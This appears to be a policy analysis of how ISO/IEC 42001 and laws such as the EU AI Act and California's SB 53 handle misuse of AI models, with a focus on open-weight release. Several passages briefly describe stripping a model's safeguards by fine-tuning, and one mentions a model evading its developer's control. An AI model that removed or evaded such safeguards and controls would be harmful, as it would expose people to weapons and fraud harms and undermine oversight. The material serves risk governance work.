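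The comparison concentrates on ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894 and safety standards such as Guide 51. It mentions ISO/IEC 42001 but does not examine it in detail, so its findings are indirect evidence here. They are still relevant because clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 refers organisations to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing risk. The comparison recommends that future standards specify in advance the possible outcomes of a risk evaluation, including withholding a release.

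Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely justified the thresholds in their frameworks or explained how a capability translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to score risks from 1 to 64. In the developer's example, mitigation lowers a risk from 49 to 5, but the developer doesn't explain how it reached those figures or why 5 is acceptable. Alder could publish an equally precise and unexplained number, so naming a threshold helps only if the company can also defend it.

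### The reply that limits belong elsewhere

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can answer that a management standard is the wrong place for a limit. The standard applies to hospitals, banks and model developers of every size, and no single number would suit them all. In other dangerous industries, regulators set the limits. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of constant operation for a single aircraft.

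British nuclear regulation uses two limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, safety engineers commonly apply the principle that an operator should reduce a risk as far as reasonably practicable. Alder's single threshold has no such middle zone, so Alder can accept a score of 10 even if a cheap measure would lower it. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a different approach.

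Even prEN 18228, a European draft standard written to support the EU's AI Act, does not specify acceptable levels of risk, though it requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability". The draft went out for comment in May 2026 and may still change before publication. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces its opening. The draft is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 in other respects. It has separate sections on setting the criteria and on evaluating the overall residual risk, so a provider with six risks of 10 would have to consider them together. A note in the draft confirms that reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional.

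The reply is persuasive about who should set limits, since an ISO committee has no obvious authority to decide how great a risk of mass death the public should bear. But an airline's management system operates alongside a numerical limit set by a regulator, and providers of general-purpose models have no equally settled figure for weapons uplift. Where the law sets no limit, clause 6.1.1 leaves the decision about acceptable risk to the company that wants to release the model.

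Defenders can also point out that the standard makes a weak choice visible. Alder's records have to show that it identified the weapons risk, how it rated that risk, and why its rule allowed it to proceed. If a disaster followed, investigators could find the score of 10 and ask the responsible managers to explain it. Managers who expect that question may choose a stricter rule, or at least get better evidence before publishing the weights. The records would also help an auditor notice if Alder had raised its threshold from 10 to 12 the week before a release.

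This is an advantage over an informal decision, but the standard only partly secures it. Clause 6.1.1 does not require anyone in particular to approve the criteria, and the provider must write them down mainly because it must document its risk assessment process. Few people outside the company would see them. Clause 6.1.3 requires Alder to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", but the standard contains no equivalent duty for risk criteria or accepted risks. A customer who wanted to know whether a certified provider followed Alder's rule or Birch's would have to ask, and the provider could decline to answer.

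## Which controls still work after the weights are public?

The controls on testing, documentation and the release decision still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer carries them out before release. The controls on monitoring, logging and repair do not cover downloaded copies. The developer may still receive reports of harm, but can do much less about them. For instance, if Alder, the imaginary company from the risk assessment example, publishes the weights of a model it also hosts, it can monitor, log and repair its hosted service but not the downloaded copies.

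### Is a file of weights an AI system?

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI systems, and a file of weights is probably not an AI system by itself. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard (ISO/IEC, 2022), defines an AI system as an engineered system that "generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions". Weights on a disk generate nothing until someone loads them into software and runs them. The same standard defines an AI component as a functional element of an AI system, which fits the file better. The guidance on resources in ISO/IEC 42001, in the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, similarly lists models alongside algorithms as tooling for an AI system.

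Alder's release still falls under the standard. Alder had to run the model to test it, so it was already developing and using an AI system before it published anything. A draft amendment that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for a vote also defines a foundation model as one that "can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks", so a developer that describes its product this way should expect other people to adapt it.

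Alder's management system does not cover a copy run by a stranger. Its scope under clause 4.3 covers Alder's own activities, including training the model, testing it and deciding to publish it, but not a fraudster's use of a download. No management system covers the fraudster's copy, but if a bank runs the same weights under its own certificate, the bank's management system covers that copy.

Alder's impact assessment extends further, because clause 6.1.4 concerns the consequences of what an organisation provides. It is less clear how long Alder must keep the assessment up to date. The controls on impact assessment apply throughout a system's life cycle, which ISO/IEC 22989 defines as running "from conception through retirement". Alder can retire its hosted model by switching it off, but published copies have no retirement date. It makes more sense to treat the life cycle as continuing while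 people use the copies, because ending it on the day of release would exclude the period in which outsiders could cause harm. Alder could keep the assessment up to date for that long, since revising it doesn't require access to anyone's computer.

### Life-cycle and information controls after release

All the controls below can work for Alder's hosted service. The last column gives their effect on copies that other people have downloaded.

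| Provision | What Alder must do | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.2 and A.6.2.3 | Document requirements and design | Unchanged; complete before release |
| A.6.2.4 | Define tests and criteria for using them | Useful if the tests include altered versions |
| A.6.2.5 | Plan deployment and meet requirements first | Strong, but only until release |
| A.6.2.6 | Define the elements of ongoing operation | Largely lapses |
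| A.6.2.7 | Provide technical documentation | Mostly unchanged |
| A.6.2.8 | Decide when to keep event logs | Lapses |
| A.8.2 | Give users the necessary information | Weaker |
| A.8.3 | Let people report adverse impacts | Reports arrive, but few remedies remain |
| A.8.4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents | Weaker |
| A.8.5 | Determine duties to report information | Unchanged |
| Clause 10.2 | Correct nonconformities and their causes | Corrects Alder's process, not the copies |

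The testing control has the same wording for both forms of release, but Alder needs to test different things for each. Its hosted service includes filters and account checks, so a test of that service measures how much harmful help a user can get despite them. Someone with the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model. The guidance in B.6.2.4 does little to highlight this difference, since it suggests test data that represent the "intended domain of use".

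Many developers appear not to have adapted their tests for open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four of the evaluation approaches they propose, and most met none. A developer could still satisfy A.6.2.4 with weak tests, because the life-cycle controls "leave many details undefined", according to the University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Implementation of 42001*.

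A.6.2.5, on deployment, applies well to publishing weights. Its guidance recommends setting criteria to meet before "release and deployment", such as passing tests and obtaining managers' approval. Alder could require retraining tests and a senior manager's signature before it publishes the weights. It could also offer the hosted service to a few customers first and stop if something went wrong, but it cannot return to an earlier stage once the weights are public.

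Control A.6.2.6, on operation, depends much more on continuing access. It requires Alder to define and document what ongoing operation needs, which "should" include monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Much of the monitoring guidance concerns production data, the data a system receives while in operation. On the hosted service, this data consists of customers' requests, but when someone runs a downloaded copy, the requests stay on that person's computer. The guidance also recommends considering whether unanticipated uses are appropriate, which Alder can still do if it learns of them from public reports.

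The logging control, A.6.2.8, requires an organisation to keep logs, at a minimum, "when the AI system is in use". The guidance limits this duty to "AI systems it deploys", which most naturally means systems the organisation runs, not copies that others download. If the duty covered those copies too, nobody could publish weights and comply.

Alder could exclude a control for the published model and give its reasons in the statement of applicability. It could also keep A.6.2.6 and document that whoever runs a downloaded copy is responsible for operating it. An auditor need not find a nonconformity in either case, but neither option would help detect misuse of the copies.

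Documentation is easier to preserve because Alder can release it with the weights. A company that builds a product on Alder's model needs to know the model's limitations and the harms Alder found. But the guidance on A.8.2 also recommends checking that users have access to current information, and Alder can't do that after someone uploads the model elsewhere under another name. Suggestions in the guidance on A.6.2.7, such as preparing a rollback plan or turning off features, make sense only for a system the developer controls.

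A full account of what the model can do once its refusals are gone would help other developers and safety researchers, but a criminal might also learn from it which abilities are worth recovering. Control A.6.2.7 requires suitable documentation for each relevant category of interested party, so Alder could publish a summary and give the sensitive results only to government testers and researchers it has vetted.

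The reporting channel that A.8.3 requires stays open after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A charity that traced such images to a model could report them to that model's developer. If the offender had used a hosted service, the developer could close the account and block similar requests. If the offender had used a downloaded copy, the developer could instead ask a website to remove the altered version, and could try to prevent the same abuse of its next model. Reports are unlikely in the fraud case because victims rarely know which model wrote a deceptive email.

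Notifying users about an incident, the subject of A.8.4, is also harder. Alder has contact details for its hosted customers, but it may have none for people who downloaded the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A public notice would reach some of these people, including some who intend harm. If Alder finds an easy way around its safeguards, it can repair the hosted service before announcing the problem. It can't repair copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, so the announcement would describe a weakness those copies still have.

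### Corrective action after release

Clause 10.2 requires corrective action when a nonconformity occurs, but a stranger's criminal use of a model is not by itself a nonconformity. Someone could use Alder's model for fraud even if Alder met every requirement.

Clause 8.1 is somewhat broader. It requires an organisation to examine what results from "unintended changes" and, where necessary, to reduce any harm they cause. The clause concerns the organisation's own operations, so it probably refers to changes in those, though an auditor might argue that it also covers an outsider's removal of the model's refusals. Even on that reading, Alder could take only the mitigating steps still possible after the weights were public.

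The limits of correction are clearer when Alder itself makes the mistake. Suppose its release criteria include a biology test, but an employee publishes the weights before anyone runs it. That would breach A.6.2.5 and trigger clause 10.2. Alder would have to control and correct the failure and deal with its consequences "as applicable", then consider what caused it and whether it could happen again.

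On the hosted service, Alder could suspend the model, run the test and restore access only if the model passed. It could still test the published weights and, if they failed, stop offering the download, alert the authorities and change its procedure so that nobody could publish a model without a test result. Clause 10.2 requires action appropriate to the effects of the failure but does not require the impossible, so these steps might be enough for Alder to properly close the nonconformity while people continued to use the failed model.

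### What can a developer still influence?

In 2025, UK AISI reviewed ways to manage the risks of open-weight models and concluded that none offers a hard guarantee, though combining several can reduce risk. Its researchers ranked curating the training data and giving auditors full access to the model among the most important. Curation reduces what a malicious user can recover, while full access lets auditors retrain the model and measure what that user might achieve. Auditors who can only send the model questions and read its answers cannot run this test.

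Some of this work has to begin before the model exists. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filtering failed, and may then have to start again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that one recent filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. The guidance in B.6.1.3 recommends deciding at which stages of development to carry out impact assessments. If Alder schedules its first assessment just before release, it will find the weapons risk too late to apply the most useful treatment without retraining the model.

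Safeguards added after training are easier to remove. UK AISI reports that someone with a few dozen training examples can undo current methods for making a finished model resist tampering within minutes. A developer can also publish content filters with the weights, but anyone running the model can switch the filters off. They are still worth including, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and companies can build them into their own products.

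**Staged release** lets a developer delay publishing the weights, which can't be undone. Alder could offer only hosted access for six months, then give the weights to vetted researchers before deciding whether to publish them. During the hosted stage, Alder could see what customers attempt through its monitoring and logs, and could still change the model or cancel the release. It would learn less about what people do when they can alter the weights. It would see some of that behaviour if it let hosted customers fine-tune the model, but researchers have shown that such services can be used to weaken safeguards.

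Publishing a model also doesn't make it equally usable by everyone. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a component from making it accessible. A very large model may need more computing power than many people can afford, while an easy interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use both open and closed models. Alder could publish the weights without a simple app for running them, which would deter some casual misusers until someone else built one.

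Licence terms still bind the people who download Alder's model and can forbid fraud and weapons work, but they are hard to enforce. Alder would first have to learn about the breach, then identify the person and perhaps bring a case in another country. Someone willing to risk prison is unlikely to fear a lawsuit over a licence. The terms have more influence on established companies, which have reputations and assets to lose. If Alder's treatment plan rates serious crime as less likely because the licence prohibits it, an auditor should ask for better evidence.

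Alder can still act after release, but its influence is limited. UK AISI notes that halting downloads can slow a dangerous model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. Alder can also monitor what other people publish. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their guardrails removed have appeared since gpt-oss was released. Tracing techniques can help identify a model's descendants, but a determined person can evade them. These techniques also need the cooperation of the websites that distribute models, and they cannot find a copy that someone keeps private.

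The standard would support this kind of monitoring but not require it. Clause 9.1 leaves Alder to decide what it needs to monitor, so Alder could search for altered versions every month or never. If it did search, the results could inform its next impact assessment and give it a reason to withhold a later model.

Nearly all of Alder's influence over malicious users therefore comes before release, and some of it before training. Withholding a model's weights is the surest way to keep them from these users, provided nobody steals them, but it affects only Alder's own model. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

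### Can existing clauses govern the release decision?

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 could reply that none of this exposes a gap in the standard, because publishing weights is a deployment decision and clauses 6 and 8 already govern such decisions. On this view, a provider that won't be able to monitor a model after release should demand stronger evidence before publishing it.

The standard's wording supports much of this reply. Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 already require an impact assessment before Alder publishes the weights, and control A.6.2.5 lets Alder make the conclusions conditions for release. OpenAI's conduct suggests that a company can work this way. It delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and published the weights only after retraining the model to estimate the worst case.

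The Tech Policy Press opinion article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly argues that regulation should require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. It would be fair to apply the same limit to both forms of release, but developers would have different ways of meeting it. Alder might meet the limit for its hosted service by monitoring accounts, but for its published model only by removing dangerous knowledge.

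The reply is less convincing about what the standard ensures. Clauses 6 and 8 do not require stronger evidence for an irreversible decision than for one Alder could reverse the next day. The review of risk treatment under clause 8.3 is also much less useful after publication, because if Alder learns that a safeguard has failed and writes a better plan, much of that plan will apply only to its next model. A developer could follow every step and still publish based on tests designed for a hosted service.

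CFG says the industry has no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced models with open weights. It recommends tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. It would prefer formal mechanisms such as ISO certification to set the rules, but considers them too slow for the pace of AI development. A company could include tiers of openness in its release criteria under ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard does not contain them.

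The reply also depends on how a provider estimates likelihood, because clause 6.1.2 does not specify the period an estimate should cover. Suppose Alder's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping a group carry out a successful weapons attack (another invented figure). If Alder hosts the model for one year and then retires it, the total chance is 0.1%. If published copies remain in use for ten years at the same annual chance, the total is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%.

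The annual chance could rise as people find better ways to retrain the model, or fall as they move to newer ones. Alder can review its estimate for the hosted service each year and withdraw the model if the risk has grown. Its estimate for the published weights has to cover the whole time people might use them, and Alder must make it before release for it to affect the decision.

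## Do laws and a company's own commitments bring misuse into the audited system?

Laws, contracts and a company's own promises can make reducing misuse a duty under its certified management system. ISO/IEC 42001 itself sets no limit on misuse, so a developer that has such a limit usually takes it from one of these sources. The standard also gives the developer some choice about which outside duties its management system will address. The main AI laws add a great deal in the weapons case but very little in the fraud case.

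### How an outside duty enters the management system

Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to determine the issues that affect its management system. The notes to the clause list legal requirements, regulators' guidelines and decisions, contractual obligations and the organisation's own policies. The notes are not binding, but a developer would struggle to convince an auditor that a law on misuse was irrelevant to its AI work.

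Clause 4.2 requires the organisation to determine which interested parties are relevant, what relevant requirements they have, and which of those requirements the management system will address. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory", which covers much more than law. Alder, the imaginary developer, might list a regulator that enforces a statute and a corporate customer whose contract requires jailbreak tests. It might also list a bank that has no contract with Alder but expects it to close fraudsters' accounts.

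The last step lets Alder note the bank's expectation and decline to address it, which is reasonable, since no company can satisfy everyone its decisions affect. But the clause does not distinguish wishes from legal duties, so Alder could also leave a statute on misuse to its lawyers and keep that work outside the management system. The statute would still bind Alder, but the ISO auditor would have less reason to ask about it. Clause 4.2 also does not itself require documentation, so a customer might find no written record of the decision. The drafters probably did not have AI misuse in mind here, because ISO uses common text for such clauses across its management system standards.

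Other clauses narrow the choice. Clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to consider the requirements referred to in clause 4.2 when it plans for risks. A developer that ignored an AI law altogether would have trouble reconciling that with either clause.

If Alder decides to meet a law through its management system, the auditor has more grounds to record a nonconformity. The standard defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, and a requirement can be an obligation imposed from outside. Suppose a law obliges Alder to test its model against attack, Alder writes the test into its procedures, and an employee skips it. The auditor could record a nonconformity even though ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require the test. The safest basis for the finding would be Alder's failure to follow its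 own procedure, because judging whether a company has broken the law is a regulator's job.

### A model with systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model separately from a system built on it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that different companies may provide the model and the system, and that each has its own duties. Alder therefore has duties as a model provider even if another firm sells the chatbot that runs on its model. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for this, since under a note to clause 4.1, AI law can inform how an organisation determines its roles.

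The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, these are models that a developer trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used, or that the European Commission has designated. Suppose Alder used 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 of the Act then requires it to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses
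- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

Article 55 covers deliberate misuse through its reference to the model's use, although it does not contain the word "misuse". Recital 110 leaves little doubt that deliberate misuse is covered. It lists intentional misuse and lower barriers to making weapons among the risks that deserve attention, and states that the risk can also depend on how a developer releases a model and whether its guardrails can be removed. A recital explains a law and creates no duty by itself, but it is good evidence of what the legislature meant. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3(13), but that definition concerns AI systems and does not settle what a model provider must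 do.

For Alder, the most important requirement in Article 55 is to "mitigate" systemic risks, because it applies whatever score Alder's own risk criteria give. Under ISO/IEC 42001, those criteria determine whether Alder must act on misuse.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, declined. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

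The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to always study four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The description of the weapons risk expressly covers help to malicious actors. Signatories must also choose safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they will release the model. The code therefore directly addresses whether a developer must consider what others could do by retraining its model's weights, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to interpretation.

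The code also has a rule on when to stop, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but may release a model only if the risks meet them. Otherwise, it must take further measures, which can include withholding the model. Alder could still propose its threshold of 12, but it would have to justify it to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these providers, and explain why a score of 10 was acceptable for an event that could kill many people.

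Publishing the weights does not release Alder from any of this. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from drawing up technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. It also exempts such providers outside the EU from appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. None of these exemptions applies if the model has systemic risk, and Article 55 has no open-source exemption.

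Some practical difficulties of open release remain. Alder must report serious incidents involving its model, but it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Under the code, its duty to secure the weights against theft ends once it publishes them, because anyone can then download them. The code's possible safeguards include filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first, both of which Alder would have to do before release.

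### Large developers in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its most extensive duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and Alder's model exceeds only the EU's. For this case, suppose that Alder trains a model above California's threshold and has enough revenue to qualify.

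Alder must then write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
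- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons case fits the first item exactly. The law almost certainly doesn't cover the fraud case, because a person directs the fraud and the losses are far too small. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts largely by itself, so an attack in which a criminal used Alder's model as an assistant at every step might not meet the definition.

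The framework must describe how Alder sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies mitigations, and how it reviews both before deploying a model. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. Alder must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. This improves on ISO/IEC 42001, under which Alder can keep its risk criteria private.

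SB 53 does not specify how strict the thresholds must be, however, so Alder could publish a lenient framework and comply with it. The law also requires Alder to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, which could lead it back to ISO/IEC 42001. Under that standard, the company decides what risk is acceptable where the law sets no limit, and SB 53 has the company make that decision in its own framework. But a developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise about misuse becomes a legal duty once it is in the framework.

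Under the law, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Alder could cite a textbook to show that a risk falls outside the definition, but a rival's open model that gives the same answers would not be enough. This prevents open-weight developers from each excusing a release by pointing to an earlier one.

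New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's, which has no such ban. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If Alder's management system covers both laws, it needs a procedure that meets the 72-hour deadline, and the natural place for it is control A.8.5, on duties to report information.

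Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Checking whether a company follows its safety framework is different from checking whether it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Alder might therefore pass one audit and fail the other on the same facts, for example if it promised a biology test in its framework but never brought that promise into its management system.

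### A developer with only a voluntary policy

A smaller developer may fall below all these thresholds. Suppose Alder has revenue of $40 million and trained its model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It has promised in a published safety policy not to release weights if a retrained version would give novices substantial help with a biological weapon. No AI-specific law requires Alder to assess that risk, but it must still do so under clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 to keep its certificate.

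Alder's policy can enter the management system in several ways. The notes to clause 4.1 list internal policies among the issues to consider, and customers who have read the promise may reasonably expect Alder to keep it. Alder could also put the promise into the AI policy that top management must establish under clause 5.2, and the risk assessment would then have to align with that policy. The firmest method is to make the biology test a condition of release under control A.6.2.5. If the promise appears only in a blog post, an auditor might never ask about it.

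ISO/IEC 42001 does not stop Alder from weakening or dropping its promise. Clause 6.3 requires it to plan changes to the management system, and an auditor could ask why the promise had disappeared, but Alder needs nobody's permission to change it. Companies can also abandon international pledges. In Seoul in 2024, a group of leading AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That pledge is stricter than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but no court can enforce it.

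A contract is harder to abandon than Alder's own policy, because the other party has to agree to the change. A hospital group could make jailbreak tests a condition of buying Alder's service. A website that distributes open models could forbid versions altered to remove safeguards. Those terms would be requirements of interested parties under clause 4.2 and would still apply after a change of management.

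### Guidance that names deliberate misuse

A company that wants to write a better policy can use guidance that deals directly with malicious users. The fullest is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that later became CAISI. The institute released this second draft in January 2025, and NIST's accompanying announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, invited comments until 15 March 2025.

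The guide seems to have stayed a draft. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), as updated in March 2026, still listed the January 2025 text as the latest version. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the orders behind the guide, within days of the draft's release. NIST has continued to work on the subject, and in November 2026 it invited comments on a separate draft about measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

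NIST AI 800-1 defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, so it avoids the dispute over the word "misuse" in ISO/IEC 42001. It covers models that are already dangerous and models that others "could easily" make dangerous by modifying them, which includes malicious fine-tuning.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers start before training by looking at how people have misused similar models already in use, then writing threat profiles. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those the model could help with, and the harm that could result. In the weapons case, Alder would have to separate written advice from laboratory work, where trials have found less evidence that models help.

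Before release, the developer tests the model and has a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to defeat its safeguards. The testers should try to find the most the model can do, including by fine-tuning it, and should allow for attackers who have more time or money than they do. They should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to possession of the weights. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require any of these tests.

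If the developer cannot manage the risk adequately, it should consider changing or delaying the release. The guide also suggests a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk the model may pose in use, because attackers keep learning after release. The margin should be larger where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. Alder's score of 10 is close to its threshold of 12, so such a margin would probably require better evidence before an open release. For weights, the guide suggests offering hosted access first and warns that a developer has very few ways to reverse a release.

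NIST says it revised the text in the second draft so that open-model developers could apply it in proportion to their risks. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft puts more weight on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools, including other models. This is fairer to a developer whose model adds no new risk, but it allows the argument that SB 53 rules out.

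A second guide, from the University of California, Berkeley, involves some of the researchers who in 2022 recommended listing "misuse cases". In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) tell developers to identify reasonably foreseeable "uses, misuses, and abuses", giving help towards weapons as an example. The word "abuses" rules out the narrow reading that misuse means only error. They include this among the minimum steps for developers, along with red-teaming, setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, and checking all these steps before each decision to proceed.

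The Berkeley profile is more closely connected to ISO/IEC 42001 than the NIST guide is. Barrett and colleagues based it on NIST's general framework and on ISO/IEC 23894, the risk management guidance that ISO/IEC 42001 refers to. A developer could therefore adopt the profile as its method without redesigning its management system. The profile also recommends that each organisation take on the risk work that it has substantially better information or ability to do than others. For an open-weight developer, that means testing what a retrained model can do, since few of the people who download the weights could test this equally well.

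Neither guide is binding, and both let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. An auditor could not record a nonconformity against Alder for ignoring them. But if Alder states in its procedures that it follows one of them, the auditor can check whether it did.

### How much of the duty comes from outside?

The balance differs between the three misuse cases.

| Case | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU rules on systemic risk | State laws on large developers |
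|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud on a hosted service | Assess; treat if the company's criteria require it | Relevant only at very large scale | Almost entirely outside |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Assess, on the better reading | Assess and mitigate if it creates a systemic risk | Relevant if it could lead to a catastrophe |
| Weapons uplift | Assess; treat if the company's criteria require it | Assess and mitigate | Publish a framework and follow it |

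For the largest developers, most of the duty to address weapons misuse comes from outside the standard. Article 55 requires mitigation, the code prohibits releasing a model with unacceptable risks, and the state laws require publication and set penalties. ISO/IEC 42001 adds the process around these rules: a documented assessment, a named manager who accepts the remaining risk, and regular review. A company could do all of that without a certificate, though audits make it harder to neglect.

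The AI laws discussed here concern catastrophes rather than fraud, and ordinary criminal law punishes the fraudster but does not regulate how the developer runs its service. Clause 6.1.4 may therefore be the only AI-specific rule that requires a developer to assess fraud, a common and predictable harm, although the developer still decides how much of it to accept.

A small developer with a voluntary policy depends most on ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires it to assess misuse, but its duty to reduce misuse comes almost entirely from promises it can withdraw. Such a developer can still publish a capable model, because the legal thresholds are based on computing power and revenue, which don't directly measure what a malicious user could do with the weights.

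## What do auditors check, and what do existing certificates show?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a developer has a process for assessing misuse and follows it, but does not have to test whether anyone can misuse the model. Several language model developers hold certificates, including IBM and Alibaba Cloud, which both publish weights, but their announcements give a buyer little information about misuse.

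### From declared scope to surveillance visits

Two standards govern the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, sets out the requirements of both in a checklist for certification bodies, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

The developer chooses what to certify, but the certification body must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, wants a certificate for its hosted service alone while it publishes the weights of the same model. An auditor could challenge that boundary. Even if the auditor accepted it, they would have to check that Alder's risk assessment dealt with connections to activities outside the boundary. The release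 would affect the certified service because attackers could practise on the downloaded copy until they found a request that also got past the hosted model's safeguards.

The audit then has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the documents that describe the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment. This takes one or two days, according to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an article by a manager at the certification body Schellman. In the second stage, which usually takes one to three weeks, the auditors interview staff, watch processes and examine records to confirm that the developer follows its own procedures.

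In the first stage, an auditor might check that Alder's impact assessment procedure includes a step on foreseeable misuse. In the second, the auditor could ask for the completed assessment of one model, interview the person who wrote it and check that the manager who accepted the residual risk had the authority to do so.

Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence, and they must tell the client that this makes their conclusions less certain. Suppose Alder has 20 models in scope and one model's assessment omits misuse. An auditor who picks five assessments at random has a 25% chance of opening the defective one. A good auditor would start with the most capable models instead, which raises that chance if the defective assessment covers one of them.

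An auditor who finds a failure must record it against a specific requirement and describe the evidence, so a general sense that a model is dangerous is not enough. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the developer has corrected any major nonconformity, but it only has to accept the developer's plan for correcting a minor one. A developer could therefore be certified before it has fixed a minor gap in its misuse assessment.

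Surveillance visits take place at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of certification. Sigman describes them as shorter reviews that focus on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. The requirement to consider misuse is in clause 6, but clause 8.4 requires the organisation to carry out its impact assessments, so an auditor can still ask to see them.

Outsiders can also prompt a check. If a bank traced a series of frauds to Alder's service, it could complain to the certification body, which would have to consider whether Alder's management system was effective. According to NABCB, the certification body may visit at short notice to investigate.

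### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of auditors

According to ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to ensure that certification bodies are competent and rigorous enough to assess AI management systems. BSI, which convened the British experts who worked on the standard, had warned of a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers. BSI says certification bodies now need to comply with the standard to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

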